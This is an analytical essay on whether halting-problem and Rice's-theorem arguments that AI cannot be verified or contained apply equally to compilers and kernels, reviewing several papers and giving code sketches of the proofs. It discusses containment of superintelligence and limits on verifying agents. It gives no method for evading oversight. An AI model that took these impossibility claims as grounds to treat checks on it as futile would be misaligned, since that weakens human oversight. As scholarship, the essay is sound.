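# Do impossibility proofs about verifying AI apply equally to compilers, operating systems and ordinary software?

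## What undecidability rules out, and what a parity argument is

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops on any given input. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Several authors have argued from these two results that nobody can verify an AI system to be safe. Critics reply that the results apply to all programs, yet engineers have proved some compilers and operating system kernels correct. This reply is a parity argument, and whether it works depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

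### Programs as input to other programs

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is the data it works on. Because a program is text, it can also be used as data. For example, a programmer can open a text editor's source code in that same editor.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this precise before electronic computers existed. He described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a tape, and showed how to code each machine's instructions as a single whole number. One example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, has a number 47 digits long. He then designed a universal machine, which takes the coded instructions of any other machine and produces the same output as that machine. In today's terms, it is a program that can run any other program given to it as data. A web browser comes close,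 since it runs whatever scripts a page contains.

### The halting problem

Solving the halting problem requires a decision procedure, which is an algorithm that always stops with the right yes or no answer for every case in a stated class. Here the class is all programs with all inputs. Many individual cases are easy. For example, a program that prints one line and ends will halt, while one whose only instruction is to start again will not.

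No such procedure exists, and the proof is short. Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, printed a version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He recalled that Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953 and that he had promptly forgotten the details. In modern notation the idea runs as follows. Suppose someone has written `halts`, which returns True for every program that stops and False for every program that does not. Then anyone can write this:

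```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True: pass     # loop for ever
    else:
        return               # stop at once
```

If `halts(contrary)` returns True, `contrary` loops for ever. If it returns False, `contrary` stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` cannot do what its author claimed.

The proof takes a candidate checker and constructs a program, `contrary`, on which that checker fails. Once the checker has returned its answer, anyone who reads the code can see what `contrary` will do. A different checker could get `contrary` right, but it would fail on another program built around it.

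Turing's 1936 paper is not quite the source of all this, though textbooks usually credit it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will print digits forever, and from this he derived that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. The symbol-printing problem converts easily into the halting problem, so Hamkins and Nenu accept that he "essentially proved" the result. They trace the self-referential argument now in use to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook.

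It is also easier to confirm that a program stops than that it never will. If a program stops, running it for long enough will show that. If it falls into a loop that exactly repeats an earlier state, an observer can detect the repetition. The hard cases are programs that run for ever without repeating a state. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints one more digit whenever it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes two apart, such as 11 and 13). Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there is a last pair, the program will keep searching larger numbers for ever after finding it, and watching the program would never establish that it had finished printing.

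### Rice's theorem

Halting is one property of programs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same limit applies to a vast family of others. The theorem concerns any property that meets two conditions:

- The property is semantic: it depends only on what a program computes. If two programs return the same results for the same inputs, and fail to stop on the same inputs, then both have the property or both lack it.
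- The property is non-trivial: at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

For any such property, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. Rice stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list, but the content is the same. Right after putting the theorem in plain words, he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

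The proof turns a decision procedure for the property into one for halting. Suppose that `has_property` decides some semantic, non-trivial property. Consider a program that never stops on any input, and assume that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, run the argument on the opposite property instead; an algorithm that decides one decides the other.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program has it. Call that program `good`. Now take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new program:

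```
def t(x):
    a(i)                # run a on i, discard the result
    return good(x)
```

If `a` stops on `i`, `t` goes on to compute exactly what `good` computes, so it also has the property, because the property is semantic. If `a` never stops on `i`, `t` never gets past its first line, whatever `x` is, so it computes the same as the program that never stops, and lacks the property. So `has_property(t)` returns yes exactly when `a` stops on `i`. We could therefore solve the halting problem by writing `t` down and passing it to `has_property`, without running `t`. Solving the halting problem is impossible, so `has_property` cannot exist.

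The construction adapts to almost anything. Course notes from the Technical University of Denmark on analysing ordinary software use a two-line program in which the first line might run for ever and the second fires nuclear weapons. Provided that the first line fires nothing itself, the program fires the weapons if and only if that line finishes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses practically the same two lines to explain an impossibility argument about superintelligent AI.

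Popular summaries often drop the two conditions. CSER's wording, that Rice's theorem rules out general procedures for "any particular property", is too strong. An algorithm can decide whether a program's text is under a thousand lines long by counting the lines. The theorem does not apply to length because length is a structural property, which depends on how the code is written, and two programs can compute the same function at very different lengths. Whether a program never returns a number above 100 is a semantic property, and no algorithm decides it for all programs.

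In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare two similar-looking properties. "Stops on every input up to *n*" is semantic, but "stops on every input within *n* steps" is not, because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same thing. A property outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable, and they note that Andrea Asperti's later generalisation of the theorem covers some properties that involve running time.

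The distinction is useful in practice because a structural rule can guarantee a semantic property. If a simple programming language allows no loops and no way for a routine to call itself, directly or through others, then every program in it stops, and a checker can confirm that a program follows the rule by examining its text. However, the rule also excludes many programs whose loops would have stopped.

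### "No algorithm for every program" and "no proof for this program"

Undecidability means that every algorithm meant to decide a property for all programs fails on at least one of them. A particular program would be unverifiable if every attempt to establish the property for that program failed. This does not follow from undecidability, because different algorithms may fail on different programs. No single program can be undecidable by itself. If one algorithm always returns "halts" and another always returns "does not halt", one of them is right for any given program and input, though this does not show which.

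CSER makes the point with an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can take any mathematical statement and produce either a proof or a disproof of it, but mathematicians still prove individual theorems, such as the theorem of Pythagoras. The two cases are closely related, because Turing derived the mathematical result from the one about machines. If a program eventually prints a 0, the record of its run up to that moment is finite and can be turned into a proof that the program prints a 0. A general test for provability would therefore also test whether any given program ever prints a 0, and no such test exists.

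The analogy has a limit, because not every true statement about a program can be proved from a given set of axioms. This holds for any axioms from which only truths follow and whose proofs a machine can check. If every program that never stops had a proof from such axioms that it never stops, halting would be decidable. A machine could run the program while generating every possible proof one after another, until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. Since halting is undecidable, some program runs forever without those axioms being enough to prove it. The argument gives no reason to believe that a particular compiler or AI system is such a program, so anyone who claims that it is needs a further argument.

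CSER goes further and holds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be overstated, since the twin-prime program is only a few simple lines and nobody yet knows whether it will ever stop printing. But engineers choose what they write, and can avoid code whose behaviour depends on open problems in number theory.

### What it means to verify a program

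An automatic verifier is sound if it never passes a bad program, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Cousot and colleagues model a verifier as an algorithm that always stops, takes a program and a claim about that program, and returns either "true" or "don't know". A verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound but useless, and one that always returns "true" is complete but passes every bad program. They prove a version of Rice's theorem, showing that a sound and complete verifier for semantic claims exists only if every claim is trivial, meaning true of all programs or of none.

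This leaves sound verifiers that sometimes return "don't know", and these can be very good. If a sound verifier passes a program, the program has the property, even if the verifier fails to pass many other programs that also have it. An engineer who gets "don't know" can rewrite the program until it passes. Rice's theorem doesn't limit how often this works for the programs people want to build.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a particular program meets a specification, a precise written statement of what the program must do. The proof covers only the requirements in the specification, and writing the specification is harder than it sounds. If the specification for a sorting routine required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items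 of the input.

Proofs about large programs are long, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Verification engineers therefore use a proof assistant, software in which people or machines write proofs and a small checker confirms each step. Undecidability doesn't prevent this. It rules out a general method that always settles whether a program has the property. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends, and people or machines can use any method to find the proof.

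Every such proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, that the proof checker is correct, and that any unverified code in the system behaves as expected. Engineers call these components together the trusted computing base. "Verified" therefore always means "meets this specification, if the trusted computing base works correctly".

### The form of a parity argument

A parity argument is an argument that whatever a proof shows about AI it must also show about ordinary software, because nothing in the proof mentions what sets AI apart. Applied to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, it has five steps:

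1. The impossibility proof applies to AI systems.
2. The proof uses no fact that is true of AI systems and false of ordinary programs.
3. So the proof applies to compilers just as it does to AI systems.
4. Researchers have formally verified some compilers.
5. So the fact that the proof applies to a program does not show that nobody can verify that program.

CSER gives a simple example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Reasoning like that in the AI argument seems to show that all programs are unpredictable, but this one is plainly predictable, so the reasoning contains a mistake.

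A parity argument is a refutation by counterexample. It challenges only the inference from Turing's and Rice's theorems to a conclusion about individual systems, not the theorems themselves. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so even a perfect parity argument would give no reason to think that anyone can verify an advanced AI system. The parity argument also works only if "verify" has the same meaning throughout. If "verify" in the AI argument means providing a guarantee with no trusted computing base and no gap between specification and intention, then a verified compiler is not a counterexample, because no compiler has ever come with such a guarantee.

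There are three ways to respond. The first is to keep the theorem about all programs but stop drawing a conclusion from it about any given AI system. The second is to accept the conclusion for all software and say that compilers are unverifiable too. This is consistent, but it requires some account of what the people who published compiler proofs have achieved, if not verification. The third is to reject step 2 by finding a disanalogy, a difference between AI and ordinary software that makes the parity argument fail. The difference must be a feature that verified software lacks, and it must help the impossibility proof reach its conclusion. For instance, it is true and important that AI systems are more dangerous than compilers, but this doesn't strengthen any step of Rice's proof.

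To judge the parity argument against AI impossibility proofs, we can first write out the premises of the AI case, then replace the AI with ordinary software and see whether any premise becomes false. We can then compare this with what researchers have proved about compilers and kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may access. Kernels are relevant to the first proposed difference between AI and ordinary software, that an AI system might run arbitrary programs, because kernels routinely run other people's programs. We also need to test three other proposed differences: that AI systems consist of learned code, that they act in open-ended environments, and that they may modify themselves.

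## Write out the case against verifying AI, premise by premise

The best-known argument that nobody can verify AI concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine that people have locked such a system in perfect isolation and want to know whether it is safe to release. Their argument combines a theorem about programs in general with an assumption that connects the theorem to superintelligence.

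### From halting to harm

The theorem concerns two functions. `Harm(R, D)` takes a program `R` and an input `D`, and returns True if running `R` on `D` will harm humans and False if it won't. `Control(R, D)` calls `Harm`, then blocks the program if the answer is True and lets it run if False. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already written perfectly reliable rules against harm in a precise programming language, so they dispute only whether programs can be checked against those rules.

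They then describe a third program, HaltHarm:

```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    T(I)               # run machine T on input I
    harm_humans()      # harm people, then end
```

This has the same form as the two-line program that fires nuclear weapons. Running `T` cannot hurt anyone by itself, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. `halt_harm` therefore harms people if and only if `T` stops on `I`. This is a valid proof of their Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

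It also proves slightly more than Rice's theorem does. `halt_harm` is one fixed program, and no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether the program will do harm. (The question is always decidable for a single program with a single input, but here the algorithm has to be right about infinitely many inputs.) However, `halt_harm` is dangerous, since anyone can make it harm people by giving it a machine that stops at once. If a program never harms anyone on any input, an algorithm that always returns False is right about it every time. Only a program that does harm on some inputs can be undecidable in this way, so the result gives no example of a harmless program that nobody can prove harmless.

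Theorem 1 rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs and inputs, because `Control` must let a program run if and only if it does no harm. A sound but incomplete controller is still possible. Alfonseca and colleagues object to heavy-handed containment for a different reason, that the most secure method could make the AI useless. They also claim that a harm checker would have to simulate the program it checks. The proof does not depend on this claim, and a checker can often establish what a program will do from its text alone.

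### From every program to one superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs. To reach superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2, which has three parts. A superintelligent program can simulate a universal machine; its input, the state of the world, includes every input that a universal machine can run; and its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Written out, the argument is:

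1. To contain a program, a controller must block it if it would do harm and let it run otherwise.
2. No algorithm does this correctly for every program and every input (Theorem 1).
3. A superintelligence can simulate a universal machine on any input and has a harmful operation available (Assumption 2).
4. So the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).
5. So total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

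Step 4 has two readings. If it means that no algorithm handles every program, it follows from step 2 alone and Assumption 2 is unnecessary. If it means that no algorithm handles a particular superintelligence, it needs Assumption 2, which is too weak, because a machine that can run any program won't necessarily run whatever program it is given and then harm people when that program stops. Alfonseca and colleagues mix the two readings when they call the superintelligence a "super-set of the Turing machines", as if one machine that can run every program were the collection of all programs.

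They explain Corollary 3 more carefully, saying that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. But they then conclude that, at best, people will face a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't follow for any given machine, since a sound but incomplete verifier never passes a harmful one.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the same argument in one step. It uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem (that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable) to claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably. Some questions about a system that can run any program are undecidable, such as which of those programs will stop, but this doesn't establish that the system's safety is undecidable.

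Alfonseca and colleagues list source code verification as another "real-world" problem that is incomputable, and note that people have made progress on such problems by accepting approximate solutions. *Why There is no General Solution to the Problem of Software Verification* (2020) offers a separate proof that no method can verify all software. So the premise that no general method exists is not in dispute for AI or for ordinary software.

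They argue that AI differs from other software because formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as train scheduling, and a superintelligence could not belong to such a class. They expect people to write it in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any program a Turing machine can run), give it powerful sensors, and feed it the state of the world, because it could not otherwise help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a prediction about which designs will be useful, and no theorem supports it. The choice of language also matters little, since a Turing-complete language can express simple programs too, such as one that prints one line and stops.

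Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from size. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine with the same number of states can write before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, and little is known even about machines with six states. They infer that a superintelligence would be even harder to check because it would have vastly more states. But size is a poor guide to how hard a program is to check. A program made of a million print commands is much bigger than a six-state machine, and it obviously stops.

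Near the end of the article, they write that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain reaction that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, confident for all practical purposes that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning lets programs adapt. They concede that computability theory "cannot answer this question", so their distinction between a superintelligence and a smartphone app doesn't come from the theorem.

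### Arbitrary models and designed ones

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues start from nearly the same theorem and draw a much more limited conclusion. An AI system is aligned if it implements the objective its builders intended. They assume that someone has already expressed this objective as a judge function, which takes an input and the model's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. The judge must reject at least one input-output pair and, for each input, accept at least one output.

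Now suppose a verifier takes any model's code and determines whether the judge would accept the model's output on every input. Melo and colleagues adapt `contrary` from the halting proof into a model that the verifier gets wrong. This model runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves only if the verdict is "aligned".

They also give a proof by Rice's theorem. It assumes that a model that never stops counts as misaligned, but a judge that sees only outputs would have nothing to reject in that case. Melo and colleagues recommend that the judge also require the model to stop, which makes the assumption hold.

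The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete for all programs. Melo and colleagues don't extend it to individual systems. "The keyword here is arbitrary," they write, and they propose building models whose alignment is provable from the start. The builder begins with a finite set of models proven to be aligned and a set of operations that provably preserve alignment, so anything built from them is also aligned. The resulting set is infinite but enumerable, so a program could list its members one by one.

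Their main example is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs, but that would take far too long for any large *L*. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The system passes each output to the judge and, if the judge rejects it, substitutes a harmless default that the judge accepts. This system is aligned by construction, provided that the model and the judge both always stop. They admit that writing the judge is the hard part in practice.

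*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how a simple loop can undo these guarantees. A language model, which generates text piece by piece, stops if its operators cap the length of its output. But a programmer can put it inside an agent, a program that keeps calling the model and acting on its answers, and the agent may run forever. The judge was also defined for a single output and may not cover what a long series of outputs does. This earlier version proposes a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

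One of their claims is too strong. Melo and colleagues write that once halting is decidable for a system, other non-trivial properties are decidable too. This is true if inputs have a maximum length, because a checker can try every input. It is false if inputs can be of any length, as this program shows:

```
def u(x):
    if stops_within(a, i, x):   # run a on i for at most x steps
        return bad_output
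    return good_output
```

`u` stops for every whole number `x`, but it returns a bad output for some `x` if and only if `a` eventually stops on `i`. An algorithm that could determine whether `u` is aligned would therefore solve the halting problem, even though we know that `u` always stops. The error doesn't affect the networks in their example, whose inputs have a fixed size, or the filter, which works for inputs of any length.

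### Finite machines and networks

Real computers have limited memory, so a defender of the impossibility argument needs to explain why it applies to them. One reply to Melo and colleagues uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about sentences of first-order logic, which describe objects and their relations using phrases like "for every" and "there is". A sentence is finitely valid if it is true in every finite structure, meaning every finite collection of objects with relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the finitely valid sentences, so no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is finitely valid.

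The proof encodes computations as structures. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run: a grid of times and tape positions, the starting state, the rule for each step, and a moment when the machine stops. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine stops, so its negation is finitely valid if and only if the machine never stops. If an algorithm could list all the finitely valid sentences, we could run it alongside the machine and solve the halting problem.

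In the reply, each finite structure represents a possible hardware configuration. Checking a system on one fixed configuration is decidable, because a checker can search every case, but guaranteeing safety across all finite configurations is undecidable. On this argument, restricting AI to finite machines that stop only moves the problem from the single machine to the collection of all machines.

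However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about all sentences taken together, and many individual sentences that cover every finite structure, such as "Everything is identical to itself", have short proofs. An engineer who wants a guarantee for one program on hardware of any size needs to prove only one sentence, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. If the program will run on only one configuration, the engineer doesn't need a proof that covers every size. The reply requires a guarantee for all configurations because an AI that modifies itself might move to one that nobody checked, but that premise is about self-modification and doesn't depend on finiteness.

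For systems with unlimited inputs, the same reply relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. Its conclusion is that a verifier working from fixed axioms will either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. Verification engineers already accept that some safe systems will go uncertified whenever they use a sound but incomplete verifier.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, puts more weight on cost. She calls a verifier tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Her "semantic barrier" is a theorem that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for a sufficiently expressive class of models. It has two parts:

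- For feed-forward networks of a common type, a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues makes verification NP-complete even for simple specifications. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists.
- For architectures that can simulate any Turing machine, Rice's theorem makes verification undecidable, however much time the verifier has.

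Agarwal says explicitly that today's language models fall under the first part. A deployed model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and limited numerical precision, so by itself it isn't Turing-complete. The argument against verifying such a model therefore depends on how long verification takes, not on the halting problem or Rice's theorem.

The semantic barrier and a separate argument that finitely many tests can't settle behaviour on unlimited inputs lead to what Agarwal calls a trilemma, in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Exact solvers for neural networks are sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Methods that calculate bounds on a network's outputs are sound and fast, but certify only a limited region of inputs. Scoring models against a proxy, as developers do when they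 train on human ratings, is fast and passes every model that meets the proxy's threshold, including some that are misaligned.

She illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 across a square region of inputs. A fast, sound bounding method certified up to 49% of the region and returned "inconclusive" from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this to confirm that the method lost completeness, but that follows only if the network met the requirement across the whole region. She reports 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, which doesn't establish whether it did.

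The trilemma also concerns classes of models. NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases become as networks get larger, so it does not apply to one network with one specification. Agarwal nevertheless begins by asking whether any procedure could certify that "an AI system" is aligned, and answers that none can over open-ended inputs. She contrasts this with a sorting algorithm, which people accept because they can prove it orders every admissible list. Her theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that no procedure gives fast, correct verdicts on every system.

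The most recent version of the argument reintroduces undecidability through the systems that language models are connected to. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a fixed language model that uses a general-purpose computer to run programs and reads the results. Given a dangerous program `q` and another program `p`, they define a "relay" agent that runs `p` on its input and then, if `p` stops, runs `q`. The relay is unsafe on an input if and only if `p` stops on it. If `p` is a universal machine, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the relay is safe.

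This is the same construction as `halt_harm`, with a language model added in the middle. It improves on Assumption 2 because many current agents do write and run code, so readers don't have to accept a prediction about superintelligence. But the relay is dangerous by design, and the theorem does not show that every agent with the same tools behaves like it. Franco and Gershenson write that the impossibility "lies directly on the programs, not necessarily on the agent". They find that if the context, values and running time are all bounded, safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

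### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, makes a different argument. Someone who trusts a proof is trusting whatever checked it. That checker could contain a mistake, so it needs checking too, and so does the checker's checker. In practice the chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can currently verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100%. He lists Rice's theorem as one of several additional obstacles, but his main argument doesn't need it.

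This regress rules out only an infallible verifier. It applies to every proof, whether it concerns a theorem in geometry, a sorting program or an AI system. Yampolskiy accepts this. He discusses mathematics and ordinary software before AI, and holds that the regress makes software "only probabilistically verifiable". He cites estimates of between 2.3 and 50 bugs per thousand lines of code, and quotes the philosopher James Fetzer on the difference between proving something about an abstract machine and about a physical one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the claim that unverifiability limits proofs, software and intelligent agents alike.

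Yampolskiy notes that AI can learn new behaviours and act semi-autonomously in unfamiliar situations. He proposes that capability and control trade off against each other, like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, but gives no proof. He argues that AI cannot be verified because an AI can itself serve as a verifier, and verifiers cannot be verified. The same reasoning applies to a proof assistant's checker, which is often a short program that people can read in full.

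The claim also gets stronger at this point. Yampolskiy quotes the researcher David Jilk as saying that no *general* automated procedure can verify that an agent will absolutely follow a set of rules. Two paragraphs later, Yampolskiy writes that AI "is unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". If "unverifiable" means "not certain to 100%", this is true of AI and of everything else anyone has proved. He applies it to his own paper, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

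| Author | Theorem or argument | Extra assumption | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans | A superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, takes the state of the world as input and can do harm | Total containment of a superintelligence is impossible |
| Melo and colleagues | No algorithm decides whether an arbitrary model is aligned | Someone has written a computable judge of acceptable outputs | Build models from parts with proofs of alignment, and make sure that they stop |
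| Reply from Trakhtenbrot's theorem | No algorithm lists every sentence that is true in all finite structures | An AI needs a guarantee that covers all finite hardware configurations | Restricting AI to finite machines doesn't make general verification possible |
| Agarwal | No verifier is sound, complete and tractable for a sufficiently expressive class of models | Alignment must hold over all inputs, and P ≠ NP for ordinary networks | Nobody can certify alignment over open-ended inputs, though partial guarantees are possible |
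| Franco and Gershenson | No algorithm identifies every input on which a certain agent runs a dangerous program | The agent can use a general-purpose computer without fixed limits | Nobody can verify agent safety in general |
| Yampolskiy | Every verifier needs another verifier, without end | Verification means complete certainty | Proofs, software and AI are all unverifiable |

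## Put ordinary software in the AI's place

The proof about `halt_harm` needs only two conditions to hold. The program's last line must do harm and end in finite time, and running the Turing machine `T` first must do no harm by itself. Many ordinary software faults meet the same conditions, so we can replace the harm with one of them and check whether every step still holds.

### Wrong machine code and leaked files

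A compiler goes wrong if its machine code behaves differently from the source code. Let `emit_wrong_code()` be a routine that takes a one-line program for printing 4 and outputs machine code that prints 5. Then anyone can write this:

```
def halt_miscompile(T, I):
    T(I)                 # run machine T on input I
    emit_wrong_code()    # output faulty machine code, then end
```

The proof now runs as follows:

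1. Suppose that `Miscompile(R, D)` is correct for every program `R` and input `D`. It returns True if running `R` on `D` outputs wrong machine code, and False if it doesn't.
2. Give it `halt_miscompile` as the program and the pair `(T, I)` as the input.
3. `T` only reads and writes its own tape, so it cannot output machine code. The wrong code therefore appears if and only if `T` stops on `I`.
4. So `Miscompile` returns True exactly when `T` stops on `I`, which would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so `Miscompile` cannot exist.

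These are the same steps that Alfonseca and colleagues take, with `Miscompile` in place of `Harm`. None of the steps depends on the program being intelligent.

For a leaked file, only the last line of the program changes, to `send_passwords()`, which sends a file of passwords to a stranger. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on software verification, explains more generally that no algorithm can take any program, set of starting states and target state and determine whether the program ever reaches the target. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because we could choose the state in which the program has stopped as the target. For a leak, the target is a state in which the password file has left the computer.

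The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* includes examples from ordinary software too. One is the "password checker problem", which is to determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts exactly one input. Rice's theorem makes this undecidable. But here is a password checker:

```
def check(x):
    return x == "swordfish"
```

It accepts exactly one input, and anyone who can read the code can see that.

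Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence. The theorem also rules out an algorithm for determining whether an arbitrary program plays legal chess, yet people had no trouble recognising the first chess programs.

Assumption 2, which connects the theorem to superintelligence, is harder to apply to ordinary software. It requires a program that can simulate a universal machine, receive any input a universal machine can run, and perform a harmful operation. A Python interpreter, which runs Python code, meets all three conditions if it has enough memory and we count leaking a file as harm. No algorithm can determine, for every script, whether running it will make the interpreter leak a file. If Corollary 3 shows that nobody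 can contain a superintelligence, it also shows that nobody can contain a Python interpreter.

A simple compiler doesn't meet the first condition, because it translates other people's programs without running them. So Assumption 2 does separate programs that run other programs from those that don't, but plenty of ordinary software runs other programs too.

### The response from Cambridge

Alfonseca and colleagues' paper had been public since 2016, but the press covered it only after a journal published it in January 2021. Many news summaries presented the paper as showing that no one can design complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER replied on 25 February that if this were true, researchers would have to move resources out of formal verification as well as AI safety, since both fields would face the same barrier.

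It objects that engineers reason successfully about sophisticated programs every day, and that researchers have even proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. It argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones.

The busy beaver problem is undecidable in general, but its five-state case has been solved. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. People believed that these machines would run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine, and the proof assistant Coq checked the result.

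CSER then disputes Assumption 2. It proposes that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and argues that even an AI better than humans at every routine task wouldn't need to run them, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. This answers the claim that containment is impossible in principle, since one feasible design would refute it. It is less convincing as a forecast, because developers already give AI agents general-purpose computers to run code on, as Franco and Gershenson's argument assumes.

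CSER also compares AI with people. Turing observed that a person with pencil, paper and strict discipline can carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. So being able to run any program doesn't make everything about a system unpredictable. The comparison doesn't help with verification, though, because nobody has ever verified a person.

CSER claims to refute only the idea that predicting what a program will do is computationally impossible. It concedes that AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice. Programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER calls "a great potential source of risk".

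One of the response's authors later condensed the argument in an online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source*. The discussion began with a different argument from the theorem, that one AI could never learn how another makes decisions by reading its code. The co-author replied that this reasoning "proves too much", because it implies that nobody can show anything about any program. That is a fair reply to anyone who draws conclusions about an individual system from Rice's theorem alone. It is less fair to Alfonseca and colleagues, who at least tried to justify that step with Assumption 2.

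Another participant in the discussion pointed to programming languages such as Coq and Idris, which they said check, before running a program, that it will stop. Coq does this by rejecting any function that it cannot establish will stop. Idris can make the same check, but also lets programmers write functions that might run forever. Both checks are structural rules, like a ban on loops, and have the same drawback.

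### Multiplication, bridges and addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already made the same argument in 2006, in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He noted that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can predict whether an arbitrary computational system implements even simple multiplication. Yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because, he explained, they "deliberately use designs" they can understand.

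He compares this with building a bridge that must carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. Civil engineers choose a design that they can show will hold at least 30 tons. They don't need a method for deciding whether any given structure would hold that much, or to know the exact weight at which their bridge would fail. A sound but incomplete verifier has the same kind of safety margin.

For Yudkowsky, the comparison is also a reason for concern. If engineers can predict chips because they understand the designs, they may be unable to predict an AI they don't understand. He warns that researchers might build AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the whole, and still believe it will be friendly. On his account, the danger comes from how people build AI, and Rice's theorem doesn't make that danger unavoidable.

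*Design, implement and verify*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the claim that no algorithm can decide whether an AI is friendly. It then observes that, taken at face value, Rice's theorem would prevent people from writing any useful software. A commenter on the post replaced friendliness with addition and wrote a program much like this one, for whole numbers `a` and `b`:

```
def odd_add(a, b):
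    if stops_within(T, I, a):   # run T on I for at most a steps
        return a + b - 1
    return a + b
```

If `T` never stops on `I`, `odd_add` always adds correctly. If `T` stops after a billion steps, `odd_add` gives the right answer when `a` is below a billion and the wrong answer otherwise. So no algorithm can determine, for every `T` and `I`, whether `odd_add` always adds correctly.

This example supports a stronger parity argument than `halt_miscompile` does. If `T` is a program that runs forever, but a given set of axioms is not enough to prove that it does, then `odd_add` is a correct adding program that nobody can prove correct from those axioms. There may well be safe AI systems whose safety nobody can prove, but the same problem arises with programs that add two numbers, and programmers avoid it there by writing `return a + b`.

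The post concludes instead that engineers must verify software while they design it and cannot verify an "opaque blob" afterwards. That does not follow from Rice's theorem, which applies equally whether the proof comes before or after the program, though it may be good engineering advice. The commenter replied that a verifier that may return "I don't know" can check finished programs too, and that large neural networks have plenty of structure for it to use. That second claim needs evidence about neural networks.

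### Computer viruses

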